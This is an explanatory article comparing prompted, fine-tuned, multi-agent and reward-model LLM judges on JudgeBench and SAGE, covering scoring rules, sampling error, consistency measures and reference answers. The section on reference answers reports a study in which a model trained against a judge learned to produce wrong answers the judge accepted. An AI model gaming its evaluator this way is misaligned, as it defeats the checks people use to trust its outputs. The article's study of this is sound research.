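# Prompted, fine-tuned and multi-agent LLM judges and reward models compared on the same tests

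## Four kinds of judge and the task they share

A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Researchers and developers also use these models to evaluate text, usually the output of other language models. The evaluating model receives a question and one or more answers, and picks the better answer or rates each one. A model or system that does this is called a judge, and the practice is usually called LLM-as-a-judge. It spread because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures such as BLEU, which count the words an output shares with a sample text, work badly when a good answer can take many forms.

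The most visible use of judges is ranking models. A leaderboard such as Arena-Hard-Auto collects many models' answers to the same questions, has a judge compare them two at a time, and converts the wins and losses into a rating for each model. Judges also choose among answers from a single model. In best-of-N selection, the model generates N answers to a question and the user receives only the one the judge ranks first.

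Developers also use judges to train models by reinforcement learning. The developer samples a group of answers to one question, the judge assigns each a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more probable. GRPO, a common algorithm of this kind, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so an answer gains only to the extent that its reward exceeds the group's average (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *RRC*).

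Judging errors do less harm in ranking than in selection and training. A ranking averages over many questions, and the models it compares may differ a lot, so scattered errors do limited harm. In selection and training, the answers come from one model and resemble each other, and an error gives the user a wrong answer or makes the model more likely to produce another like it. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) split their test suite to reflect this difference. One half has six answers per question from six models of different ability levels, and the other has six from a single model.

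### One pair, four designs

A correctness pair consists of two answers to the same question, one verified as correct and the other as incorrect. For example, the question might be how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5. Answer A adds the 33 multiples of 3 to the 20 multiples of 5, subtracts the 6 multiples of 15 that were counted twice, and correctly gets 47. Answer B follows the same steps in the same tone, but rounds 100/15 = 6.67 up to 7 instead of down, and gets 46. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) assembled 350 much harder pairs for *JudgeBench* and tested judges of all four designs on them.

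A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model given only instructions. It receives the instructions, the question and both labelled answers as one text, and writes a response from which a short program extracts the verdict. The instructions determine how much the model writes before that verdict. The plainest prompt in JudgeBench, called Vanilla, permits only "Output (a)" or "Output (b)", with no explanation. The prompt from the Arena-Hard leaderboard requires the model to write its own solution first, compare both answers with it, correct their mistakes, and finish with one of five labels that range from A being significantly better to B being significantly better. This could matter for the pair above, because the longer prompt requires the model to count the multiples of 15 before it reaches a verdict. *Who can we trust?* (2026) skips the written verdict and instead uses the probabilities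 that the model assigns to the tokens "A" and "B".

A fine-tuned judge has the same kind of input and output, but its developers have trained an existing language model further on examples of judging. Each example consists of a question, two answers, and the verdict of a person or of a stronger model such as OpenAI's GPT-4. In the simplest version, given by Wang and colleagues, training minimises −log π(w = l | s), where s is the prompt with the question and both answers, l is the label in the data, w is the label that the model generates, and π is the model's probability. This makes the recorded verdict more probable. Many developers add written explanations to the examples. Prometheus 2, a family of open judges, writes feedback and then "A" or "B". JudgeLM, another family of open judges, first gives each answer a score out of ten and then explains the scores. For the pair above it might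 print "8 6", and the higher score decides. In reinforcement learning, a generative reward model is a model that developers train to supply rewards and that writes an assessment before its verdict. It works like a fine-tuned judge and differs only in its intended use.

A reward model writes nothing. Its developers take a language model and replace the output layer that predicts the next token with one that converts the model's final internal state into a single number. The reward model processes the question together with Answer A and returns, say, 2.1. In a separate run it processes the question with Answer B and returns 1.3. The first number is larger, so A is better. The training data are pairs in which someone has marked the preferred answer, and the link between numbers and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model:

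P(A is better than B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

With the numbers above the difference is 0.8 and the probability is 0.69. Training adjusts the model until the formula gives high probability to the preferences in the data. Since only the difference enters the formula, adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality. A score of 2.1 does not mean "good", and it is not comparable with a score on some other question. (In GRPO the arbitrary constant does no harm, because subtracting the group's mean removes it.)

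*CAMEL* (2026) describes a tradeoff between scalar scores and written judgments. Scalar reward models are efficient and stable, but their scores give the user no reasoning to inspect. A written judgment can be transparent, but every token takes more compute. Decision models, a newer type, also write no text and answer a typed question such as "A or B?" with probabilities in one pass.

A multi-agent judge combines the outputs of several model instances. In a panel, the members work separately. If three models return A, B and A, the majority verdict is A. In a debate, each instance receives what the others have written before it gives its final verdict. ChatEval is a debate, and in JudgeBench it consisted of two instances of OpenAI's GPT-4o with the roles "General Public" and "Critic". They exchanged messages for at most four turns, then each scored both answers from 1 to 10, and Tan and colleagues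 averaged the scores for each answer. If General Public gives Answer A an 8 and Answer B a 6, while Critic gives them 7 and 8, the averages are 7.5 and 7, so A wins even though Critic favoured B. Each member of a multi-agent judge is itself a judge, in this case a prompted one, so the design is mainly a way of combining the other kinds.

### Pairwise and pointwise judging

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) represents a judgment as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where a judge J receives n candidate answers and returns a result R. Judging is pointwise when n = 1 and pairwise when n = 2. These terms describe the input. ChatEval and JudgeLM return scores, but they judge pairwise because they receive both answers in the same call. A reward model of the kind described above is pointwise by construction. Prompted and fine-tuned judges can work either way, and switching a prompted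 judge only requires rewording the prompt. With the templates in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge gives a single answer a whole number from 1 to 10, or responds to two answers with "A", "B" or a tie.

In pairwise judging, the difference between the two example answers is easy to locate, because they agree until one has a 6 where the other has a 7. A pointwise judge has to find the error in Answer B without seeing Answer A, and if it gives both answers an 8, its scores don't show which is better.

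Pairwise judging has drawbacks with larger sets of answers. A pointwise judge needs 16 calls to score 16 answers, while a pairwise judge needs 120 to compare every pair. The verdict on a pair may also depend on which answer comes first, so careful users run each pair in both orders, which takes 240 calls. Pairwise verdicts can also form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which is impossible with numerical scores. Training algorithms need a number for each answer, so pairwise verdicts have to be converted into scores. Wang and colleagues describe two ways to do this, one using the probability that an answer beats a fixed comparison answer and the other counting its wins against the rest of the group.

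### Preference and correctness

Tests of judges differ in how they define "better". Most early tests defined it as what human evaluators had preferred, so a good judge was one that agreed with them. JudgeBench and its successors count a verdict as right only if it picks the answer confirmed by a check against a known solution.

On hard questions, the answer people prefer is not always the correct one. Tan and colleagues argue that crowdworkers under time pressure may favour the answer that is longer or seems more plausible, and that this gets worse as questions get harder. People also disagree about which answer is better. Feng and colleagues cite agreement of 66% in AlpacaFarm and 63% in MT-Bench, two well-known sources of human judgments. A reward model trained on such data learns whatever the evaluators responded to, so it learns correctness only as far as they noticed it. Some test designers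 therefore measure preference and correctness separately. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for instance, reports the preference and correctness parts of one benchmark, PPE, in separate columns.

Tan and colleagues propose that a judge should first check whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether it is factually and logically correct, and only then consider style. Their example is the question "What is the capital of Spain?" The reply "1+1=2" is true, but it should lose to "Barcelona", which is false but at least attempts the question. "Barcelona" should lose to "Madrid", even if the wrong answer is phrased more appealingly. This ordering is a value judgment that no experiment could establish, but it seems hard to dispute for questions with a checkable answer. A poem or a letter of condolence contains little that can be checked for correctness, so human preference may be the only standard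 available.

Several published judges have instructions with different priorities. Arena-Hard's prompt mentions concision and, where needed, creativity. ChatEval's Critic is told to check "fluent writing, clear sentences, and good wording in summary writing", which is poorly suited to a question about multiples of 15. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, chose a rubric about factual correctness for Prometheus 2. A low score for ChatEval on correctness pairs could therefore be due to the debate method itself or to this prompt.

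### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

Judges that differ in design also differ in their prompts and other parts of their set-up. The table gives the set-up of seven judges from JudgeBench (8B means eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model).

| Judge | Design | Base model | Output | Limit on generated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | prompted | GPT-4o | label only | 1,024 tokens |
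| Arena-Hard | prompted | GPT-4o | own solution, comparison, label | 4,096 tokens, with one extension of 4,096 |
| JudgeLM | fine-tuned | Vicuna 7B, 13B or 33B | two scores | 16 tokens |
| Auto-J | fine-tuned | Llama-2-13B-chat | comparison, then label | 1,024 tokens |
| Skywork critics | fine-tuned | Llama-3.1 8B or 70B | label only | 2,048 tokens |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | reward model | Llama-3.1 8B | one number per answer | no text |
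| ChatEval | debate | two instances of GPT-4o | discussion, then scores | four turns of discussion |

If Arena-Hard beats JudgeLM here, the cause could be the design, the much stronger base model, the prompt, or the several thousand extra tokens. Later work has the same problem. *RightDiff* (2026) compares prompted judges such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with scalar reward models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and several generative reward models, each built on whatever base model its developers chose. Such a comparison can identify the highest-scoring system but not the reason for its score.

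**Base model.** Feng and colleagues compared six fine-tuned judges with the models they were trained from, and ChatEval with a single judge on the same model. A panel of different models has no single base, so they compared panels with their best individual member. Tan and colleagues also compared the Skywork critics with the Llama models they were trained from, but they used the Arena-Hard prompt for the Llama models and Skywork's own, much shorter prompt for the critics, so the two groups differed in both training and prompt.

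**Training data.** *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models tend to prefer text from their own base model, and that the source of their training data separately affects their preferences. A comparison of two trained judges must therefore use the same base model and training data for both. Wang and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative reward model on the same preference data, starting from the same copy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The match is still imperfect because the data include human-written rationales, which the generative model can learn from but the scalar model's training formula cannot use.

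**Prompt and input.** In a second experiment, Tan and colleagues kept the Arena-Hard prompt and changed the model, which isolates the model's effect. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, gave 14 decision models and four text-writing judges the same questions and rubric, and added a text-writing control the same size as one of the decision models. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested every combination of prompt detail, model and, depending on the task, either rating scale or reasoning effort. They note that researchers rarely vary such choices within one study, so two studies can reach different conclusions about the same facts. However, they tested only prompted judges.

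The material a judge is given also matters, and *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) varied only that. In JudgeBench, the material also differed between judges, though not by design. JudgeLM can process only 2,048 tokens at once, so Tan and colleagues cut off the beginnings of long answers, and JudgeLM compared fragments of them while other judges had the full text.

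A debate uses several times as much computation as a single verdict, and one model could use the same amount for repeated attempts. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) therefore compares a procedure with several roles against a vote of five and against a larger single judge. *SLMJury* (2026) separates debates with a limit of 8,192 tokens from those with a limit of 4,096, so that the effects of budget and design are not confused. Equal limits do not guarantee equal use. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), a study of question answering, capped single answers, three-way votes and debates at 960 generated tokens each, but the debates on one of its two datasets rarely came close to that cap.

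Arena-Hard judges can declare a tie, which Vanilla judges cannot do. Both kinds may also reverse their verdict when the two answers are swapped. Tan and colleagues count a reversal as an error, whereas Subramanian averages the probabilities from the two orders, so the same outputs can yield different accuracies under the two scoring rules.

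## How the tests are built and scored

Tan and colleagues took both the right and the wrong answer in each JudgeBench correctness pair from a single model, GPT-4o. They decided against using two different models because a weaker model's mistakes may be too easy to spot, a judge could go by the models' recognisable styles instead of correctness, and judges tend to favour text from their own model.

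### How JudgeBench makes its pairs

The questions come from existing collections, and a program can check their answers. MMLU-Pro supplied the knowledge questions, which are college-level exam questions in 14 disciplines with up to ten options each. LiveBench supplied the reasoning questions, including logic puzzles, and the mathematics questions, from competitions such as the AMC 12. LiveCodeBench supplied programming problems from contest sites such as LeetCode and Codeforces.

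GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the program marked every answer. Tan and colleagues kept only the questions that had both right and wrong answers, and built pairs from those. They reasoned that a model that solves a problem on only some attempts will also have trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones. As a check, they had GPT-4o solve the problems directly. It got 54.57% right, close to the 56.57% it scored as a judge with the Arena-Hard prompt. The similar scores are weaker evidence than they look, because guessing gets a solver about 10% on a ten-option question and gets a judge considerably more.

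The filter removes most questions, because GPT-4o gave both right and wrong answers to only 347 of the 1,400 from MMLU-Pro. This doesn't matter for best-of-N selection, where a judge can only make a difference if the answers include both kinds. But it means a JudgeBench score estimates a judge's accuracy on questions where the answering model is unreliable, not on exam questions in general.

Automatic marking sometimes fails a correct answer because of its format. If such an answer served as the "wrong" one in a pair, a judge could identify it by its formatting without checking any of the reasoning. Tan and colleagues therefore added a second check, in which GPT-4o-mini extracted the final solution from each answer and decided whether it was correct regardless of format. They dropped the answers on which GPT-4o-mini and the automatic marker disagreed, and confirmed by hand that format errors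 had caused the disagreements. Both checks cover only the final result, so an answer to a multiple-choice question that reaches the right letter through a bad argument can still count as correct.

The finished test has 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. (The paper's appendix lists 46 mathematics pairs, but only 56 fits the total and the published percentages.) The correct answers average 562 tokens and the incorrect ones 561, so a judge that prefers longer answers should gain almost nothing from that preference.

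### The handicap of the model that wrote the pairs

The test is harder for GPT-4o than for other models of similar ability, because GPT-4o wrote both answers and the filter kept only questions on which it was unreliable. Tan and colleagues measured the effect by building another 270 pairs from the answers of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs and 44.8% on its own.

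Claude's pairs are harder for other models too, which explains part of that drop. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's, even though it no longer had the disadvantage of judging its own answers. In Subramanian's rerun, four decision models that had written neither set scored between 5 and 9 points lower on Claude's pairs. If the extra difficulty accounts for about that much of Claude's drop, the remaining 11 to 14 points come from judging its own answers. This estimate is rough because the two studies scored their judges differently.

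In the 2024 comparison, Vanilla, Arena-Hard and ChatEval all ran on GPT-4o, so they had to judge their own model's answers. The Skywork judges and the reward models did not have this handicap.

### The 2024 results

The table gives the highest-scoring judge of each design in Tan and colleagues' comparison, in per cent.

| Design | Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
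| Prompted | Arena-Hard prompt with GPT-4o | 50.65 | 54.08 | 75.00 | 59.52 | 56.57 |
| Fine-tuned | Skywork critic, 70B | 55.84 | 55.10 | 73.21 | 47.62 | 57.43 |
| Multi-agent | ChatEval with GPT-4o | 32.47 | 31.63 | 44.64 | 30.95 | 34.00 |
| Reward model | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 59.74 | 66.33 | 83.93 | 50.00 | 64.29 |

The prompted entry is the best published judge that Tan and colleagues ran, and the same prompt scored higher with some stronger models. ChatEval was the only multi-agent judge they tested. All the fine-tuned judges except Skywork's scored below 50%, partly because many of their verdicts were contradictory, tied or unreadable.

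At face value, reward models came first by seven points, prompting and fine-tuning tied, and debate failed. How much this ranking reflects differences between the judges depends on the scoring rule and the size of the test.

### What strict scoring does

Under strict scoring, the judge gets credit for a pair if it picks the correct answer in both orders, or picks it in one order and declares a tie in the other. It gets no credit for two ties or for verdicts that contradict each other. Tan and colleagues justify this by arguing that a judge whose verdict changes with the order is either guessing or unable to tell the answers apart reliably.

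A reward model scores each answer separately, so it can't contradict itself in this way. This gives it an advantage that doesn't reflect judging ability. The next table shows the average score judges would get if their verdicts were unrelated to which answer was correct. The half-credit column averages the scores for the two verdicts, with a tie worth half a point, so a contradictory pair or two ties gets half a point.

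| Way of guessing | Strict scoring | Half credit |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin on every call | 25% | 50% |
| Picks A, B or a tie at random on every call | 33% | 50% |
| Always picks the answer shown first | 0% | 50% |
| Always declares a tie | 0% | 50% |
| Gives each answer a random number (a reward model) | 50% | 50% |

The coin-flipper has to be correct twice, which has a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5). With ties allowed, three of the nine equally likely combinations of two verdicts earn the pair: correct twice, correct then tie, and tie then correct. Some real judges behave much like those in the rows at 0%. Tan and colleagues ran Mistral-7B, a small open model, with the Vanilla prompt, and it picked the first answer in 624 of 700 calls and scored 7.43%. With the Arena-Hard prompt, it declared a tie in 618 of 700 calls and scored 6.57%.

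The 50% baseline that Tan and colleagues call random guessing is right only for reward models and for any other judge that picks a response at random and sticks with it. They describe GPT-4o with the Vanilla prompt, at 50.86%, as no better than random, but a judge that flipped a coin on every call would score about 25%.

Suppose a reward model and a prompted judge can each tell the answers apart on 30% of the pairs and must guess on the other 70%. Half of the reward model's guesses are right, so it scores 30 + 35 = 65%. The prompted judge scores 30 + 17.5 = 47.5% if it flips a coin on each call, and only 30% if it always guesses the first answer. Strict scoring therefore puts up to 35 points between two judges that are equally good at telling the answers apart.

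In the real results, Skywork's 8B critic, a fine-tuned judge, scored 53.43%, or 187 of the 350 pairs. It gave contradictory verdicts in the two orders on 66 pairs (18.86%) and picked the wrong answer in both orders on the remaining 97. Each contradictory pair contains one right verdict and one wrong one, so giving half credit for them adds the equivalent of 33 correct pairs and raises the critic's score to 220 out of 350, or 62.9%. Skywork's reward model on the same 8B Llama base scored 62.29%, or 218 pairs, so half credit changes its lead of about nine percentage points into a deficit of two pairs.

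For the 70B critic, with 201 pairs right and 64 contradictory, the same calculation gives 66.6%, higher than the 64.29% of the best reward model in the comparison. These half-credit figures are calculated from Tan and colleagues' tables; the paper reports only strict scores. It gives contradiction rates only for the fine-tuned judges, so GPT-4o and ChatEval can't be rescored this way. But for the Skywork judges, it is clear enough that the reward models' lead in 2024 came from the scoring rule.

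Which rule is better depends on how someone will use the judge. Half credit gives the expected accuracy of a single call with the answers in random order. Strict scoring suits a user who always runs both orders and can't use a contradictory result. It is reasonable for comparing text-writing judges with one another, since any of them can change its verdict when the order changes, but poor for comparing them with reward models, whose verdicts stay the same even when they are uncertain.

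### Sampling error

With 350 pairs, chance in the selection of questions also affects the scores. The usual 95% margin for an accuracy p measured on n pairs is

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The margin of error for an accuracy near 57% on 350 pairs is about 5 points either way. It grows to about 8 points on the 154 knowledge pairs, 10 on the 98 reasoning pairs, 13 on the 56 mathematics pairs and 15 on the 42 coding pairs. Subramanian repeatedly resampled the same 350 pairs and also got a margin of about 5 points.

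The best fine-tuned judge in the 2024 table got 201 pairs right and the best prompted judge got 198. That three-pair difference is no evidence that either design is better. GPT-4o beat the best reward model only in coding, by 25 pairs to 21, which is also too small a difference to be good evidence. ChatEval's deficit of more than 20 points is far too large to be due to sampling chance.

Two judges can be compared somewhat more precisely when they are tested on the same pairs, because a pair that both get right or both get wrong doesn't affect the difference between their scores. If they disagree on d of the 350 pairs, the margin on the difference is about ±1.96 × √d/350, which is 6 points when d is 120 and 3 points when d is 30. The margins Subramanian found for such differences on JudgeBench are mostly in this range. Gaps of two or three points between judges are common in this literature,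 but a test of this size usually can't distinguish them from zero.

Tan and colleagues checked whether the test was large enough by expanding the knowledge set from 154 pairs to 770 and running six models on both versions. The models ranked in the same order on both, but their scores moved by up to 4.3 points. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 50.65% to 46.49%. This suggests that the smaller set can rank models whose scores are far apart, and shows that differences of a few points mean little.

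Verdicts also vary between repeated runs, but apparently not by much. Tan and colleagues set their judges to choose the most probable token at each step wherever they could, which removes most of the randomness. Subramanian sent 50 JudgeBench pairs twice to five decision models. Four models gave the same verdicts both times, and the fifth changed its verdict on 4% of the pairs.

### Why the 2026 figures need converting

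Subramanian's November 2026 rerun uses the same 350 pairs with order-averaged scoring. Suppose a judge gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The judge picks the correct answer in only one order, so it earns no points under strict scoring and half a point under half-credit scoring. Under order-averaged scoring it earns the full point, because the average of the two probabilities is 0.65, which is above 0.5.

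An approximate conversion is possible for some of the judges. When a judge has no tie option, every contradictory pair contains exactly one right verdict, so

strict accuracy = one-call accuracy − ½ × contradiction rate.

The last column of the table shows the results of this calculation using Subramanian's figures. The results are approximate, partly because a few of the judges' outputs were invalid.

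| Judge | Order-averaged | One call | Contradictory pairs | Strict, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B (a small decision model) | 66.6% | 63.3% | 38.6% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% | 69.9% | 29.3% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning mode | 84.4% | 84.4% | 9.7% | 80% |

Under strict scoring, Haiku 5.5 would be about level with GPT-4o, although its 70.1% is well above the 56.57% listed for GPT-4o in the 2024 table. GPT-4o was at a disadvantage because it judged its own answers, but it could write out a solution first, while Haiku could write only a verdict and a probability. Kev-4B loses more than 20 points when its score is converted to strict scoring and would fall well behind GPT-4o.

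The choice of scoring rule matters less as judges become more consistent. In reasoning mode, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave contradictory verdicts on only 1.4% and 2.6% of the pairs, so their scores of over 90% would be nearly the same under any of the three rules. The improvement since 2024 is real for these judges, but an apparent gain of ten or fifteen points for a small, inexpensive judge could come entirely from the choice of scoring rule.

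### SAGE: measuring consistency without correct answers

A strict score reflects both whether a judge picks the correct answer and whether it makes the same choice when the order of the answers changes. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues published SAGE, which tests only consistency. Because SAGE doesn't need an answer key, it can include open-ended questions that don't have one.

SAGE has 650 questions. Some come from five categories of RewardBench 2 (factuality, focus, precise instruction following, mathematics and safety), and the rest come from WildChat-1M, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. In the SAGE-Easy half, the answers come from six different models, ranging from Gemini 2.5 Pro to a Llama model with one billion parameters. In the SAGE-Hard half, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The six answers to each question make 15 pairs, and the judge compares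 each pair in both orders, so it gives 30 verdicts per question.

Write y_ij for the verdict when answer i comes first and answer j second. It is 1 if answer i wins, −1 if answer j wins, and 0 for a tie. A consistent judge gives opposite values when the order changes, so that y_ij = −y_ji. The first measure is the share of pairs for which this fails. Feng and colleagues call it Intra-Pair Instability, or IPI:

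IPI(Q) = (number of pairs i < j with y_ij ≠ −y_ji) / (n(n − 1)/2),

where Q is the question and n is the number of answers. A judge that flips a coin on every call has an expected IPI of 0.5, and one that always picks the first answer has an IPI of 1. The rule is slightly harsher than JudgeBench's, because a tie in one order and a win in the other counts as a contradiction. Feng and colleagues also ran the models at their default randomness settings, so IPI includes some random variation as well as the effect of order.

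The other measure, Weak Total Order Violation or TOV, concerns the whole set of verdicts on a question. If the verdicts fit together, they correspond to a ranking of the six answers, possibly with ties. TOV is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to make this true:

TOV(Q) = min over all rankings O of (number of ordered pairs i ≠ j with y_ij ≠ p_ij),

where p_ij is the verdict that ranking O implies.

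Suppose a judge compares three answers, X, Y and Z. It prefers X to Y and Y to Z in both orders, but between X and Z it picks whichever comes first. One of the three pairs is contradictory, so IPI is 0.33. Changing the single verdict in which Z beat X gives the ranking X, Y, Z, so TOV is 1. Now suppose the judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each in both orders. No pair is contradictory, so IPI is 0, but the preferences form a cycle. A consistent ranking requires reversing at least one preference in both orders, so TOV is 2.

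In practice the two measures are almost the same. Every contradictory pair requires at least one change, so with six answers, which form 15 pairs, TOV is at least 15 × IPI. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on SAGE-Hard, IPI is 0.250, which gives a minimum TOV of 3.75, and the measured TOV is 4.08. Across the 13 general-purpose models that Feng and colleagues tested on SAGE-Hard, circular preferences and other conflicts between pairs add only 0.2 to 0.9 changes per question to those required by contradictions between the two orders. A low TOV therefore adds little evidence in favour of a judge that already has a low IPI.

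The results support the distinction between ranking different models and choosing among one model's answers. IPI and TOV were roughly three times as high on SAGE-Hard as on SAGE-Easy, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of the 13 judges, IPI rose from 0.072 to 0.250. In the abstract, Feng and colleagues report that both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, but their results table lists 0.436 for GPT-5-Chat, the version of GPT-5 they tested.

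### From consistency to correctness

If the six answers to a question have a true ranking, with ties allowed, a judge that contradicts itself must have made some errors. Its errors are the verdicts that differ from that ranking. TOV is the smallest possible number of differences between the judge's verdicts and any ranking, so the judge must have made at least that many errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's TOV of 4.08 on SAGE-Hard therefore implies that, on average, at least 4.08 of its 30 verdicts per question were wrong, or about 14%. Questions of taste may have no true ranking, in which case TOV doesn't give a minimum number of errors.

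The bound works in only one direction. A judge that always prefers the longer answer has an IPI and a TOV of zero (if two answers of equal length count as a tie), but it would probably score around 50% on JudgeBench, where right and wrong answers have nearly the same average length. A judge that called every pair a tie would also get a perfect result on SAGE but score 0% on JudgeBench. A reward model's preferences can't be contradictory or circular, whatever it has learned, so SAGE's measures can't distinguish a good reward model from a bad one.

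Feng and colleagues nevertheless argue that SAGE is a good substitute for measuring accuracy. They compared the 13 models' SAGE results with their error rates on 599 of the questions for which RewardBench 2 has correct labels. The rank correlation was 0.89 for IPI and 0.88 for TOV, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models in exactly the same order. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, a test in which the worse answer is written to look appealing, the correlations were about 0.8.

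Those are high correlations, but the 13 models range from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Stronger models tend to be both more accurate and more consistent, so almost any measure of ability would correlate with accuracy across such a group. The correlations don't show that the more consistent of two similar judges is the more accurate one, which someone choosing between designs on the same base model would need to know. The individual results also give some reason for doubt. On SAGE-Hard, Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, was more consistent than GPT-5-Chat (an IPI of 0.388 against 0.436), but it would be surprising if it were also the better judge. On the mathematics questions, GPT-5-Chat was the more consistent of the two (0.287 against 0.376).

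The comparison with people also needs care, because the human figure includes disagreement between two people, while each model's figure compares the model only with itself. Feng and colleagues had twenty graduate students judge answers to 50 of the questions, and gave the two orders of each pair to different students so that nobody could remember an earlier verdict. The students' IPI on SAGE-Hard was 0.332, worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and Feng and colleagues conclude that human judgments are an unreliable standard.

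## Prompted judges: instructions, reference answers and repeated sampling

Users can change how a prompted judge works without training it. They can have the model solve the problem before it compares the answers, give it a known solution, name the qualities that matter, or run it several times and average the scores. Some of these changes help a lot, although part of the measured gain comes from the scoring rules.

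### Solving first, then comparing

Tan and colleagues ran GPT-4o on JudgeBench with two prompts. The Vanilla prompt allows only a verdict, while the Arena-Hard prompt requires the model to write its own solution and compare both answers with it. The table gives the number of pairs GPT-4o judged correctly under strict scoring, calculated from the published percentages.

| Category | Pairs | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Change |
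|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | 68 (44.16%) | 78 (50.65%) | +10 |
| Reasoning | 98 | 47 (47.96%) | 53 (54.08%) | +6 |
| Mathematics | 56 | 37 (66.07%) | 42 (75.00%) | +5 |
| Coding | 42 | 26 (61.90%) | 25 (59.52%) | −1 |
| All | 350 | 178 (50.86%) | 198 (56.57%) | +20 |

The loss on coding is a single pair, too few to show a real difference. The overall gain of 20 pairs could also be due to chance. By the formula for two judges tested on the same pairs, it exceeds the 95% margin only if the two prompts led to different results on at most 104 of the 350 pairs, and the paper doesn't report how many results differed.

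The prompts differ in more than the solution step. Arena-Hard allows ties, and strict scoring still gives credit for one right verdict and one tie. Vanilla doesn't allow ties, so a model that would have called a tie in the second order has to guess, and it loses about half of such pairs. Arena-Hard also lets the model write thousands of tokens of comparison. Tan and colleagues didn't test these changes one at a time, so some of the 20 pairs may be due to them rather than to solving the problem first.

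They tested one other long prompt, from Google's Vertex AI evaluation service. It has the model assess each answer for instruction following, groundedness, completeness and fluency before comparing them, but it doesn't require the model to write a solution. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 44.57% through the service and 47.14% with the Arena-Hard prompt, a difference of nine pairs that chance could easily produce.

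### How a reference answer changes the task

The solution an Arena-Hard judge writes serves as a reference answer. With a reference, the judge can often compare final results instead of having to follow the reasoning in both answers and find the mistake. In the earlier example about counting the whole numbers from 1 to 100 divisible by 3 or 5, Answer A gives 47 and Answer B gives 46. A judge with a reference of 47 can pick A without noticing that B rounded a number the wrong way.

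A judge that writes its own reference may get it wrong. If it makes the same rounding mistake as Answer B, it gets 46 and picks B because the reference seems to confirm that answer. If it forgets to subtract the multiples of 15, it gets 53, which matches neither answer, and it has to judge the reasoning instead. So a wrong reference does the most harm when it repeats the mistake in the wrong answer. GPT-4o seems especially likely to repeat such mistakes when judging JudgeBench, because it also wrote the wrong answers.

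*Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that a judge's self-written reference answers improved its verdicts on questions it had initially answered correctly and worsened them on questions it had got wrong. The paper therefore recommends the method mainly for judges that are already accurate in the subject being judged.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a much larger benefit in a harsher setting. A model trained against a judge that had no reference answer learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. The judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it marked as correct, was 0.719. It fell to 0.012 when the judge had to commit to its own answer first. Using stronger judges, telling the judge to recompute the solution, or combining several judges did not remove the problem.

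Recomputing didn't help, possibly because a model that has just read a plausible solution tends to reproduce it. If so, the Arena-Hard prompt could have the same weakness, because the model reads both answers before it writes its own. The false-positive rate also doesn't measure how often a judge rejects correct answers. A judge that rejected every answer would have a false-positive rate of zero, and a judge that commits to a wrong answer will reject correct ones.

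### References from outside the judge

A user who already has a correct solution can avoid this risk by giving it to the judge. *No Free Labels* (2025) tested judges with human-written references, using 1,200 answers that people had labelled and a new set of finance questions called BFF-Bench. Its data on Hugging Face includes a request to compare the cost, equity and consolidation methods of reporting one company's ownership of another. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* of the paper, judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves, and good human references greatly improved their agreement with human annotators. OpenTrain's *LLM Judges Are Measurement Systems, Not Oracles* adds that a weaker judge with human references can beat a stronger one whose references come from a model. Both sources are companies' summaries of other people's research, so they are better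 evidence that human references help than of how much they help.

Having people correct a judge's own reference answers can help only slightly when those answers are already good. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used the adversarial part of LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can recognise the answer that follows the instruction. GPT-4o scored 86.8% with references it had written itself and 88.4% after people had corrected some of them. LLMBar has only 419 pairs in total, so this gain is at most seven pairs.

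Supplying a reference also changes what counts as a right verdict. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes the verdict as v = LLM(q, r, c), where q is the question, r the reference and c the candidate answer. An ideal judge grades c against r, so it should accept a wrong answer if the reference contains the same error. The judge's accuracy then depends on whether the people who wrote the references got the answers right.

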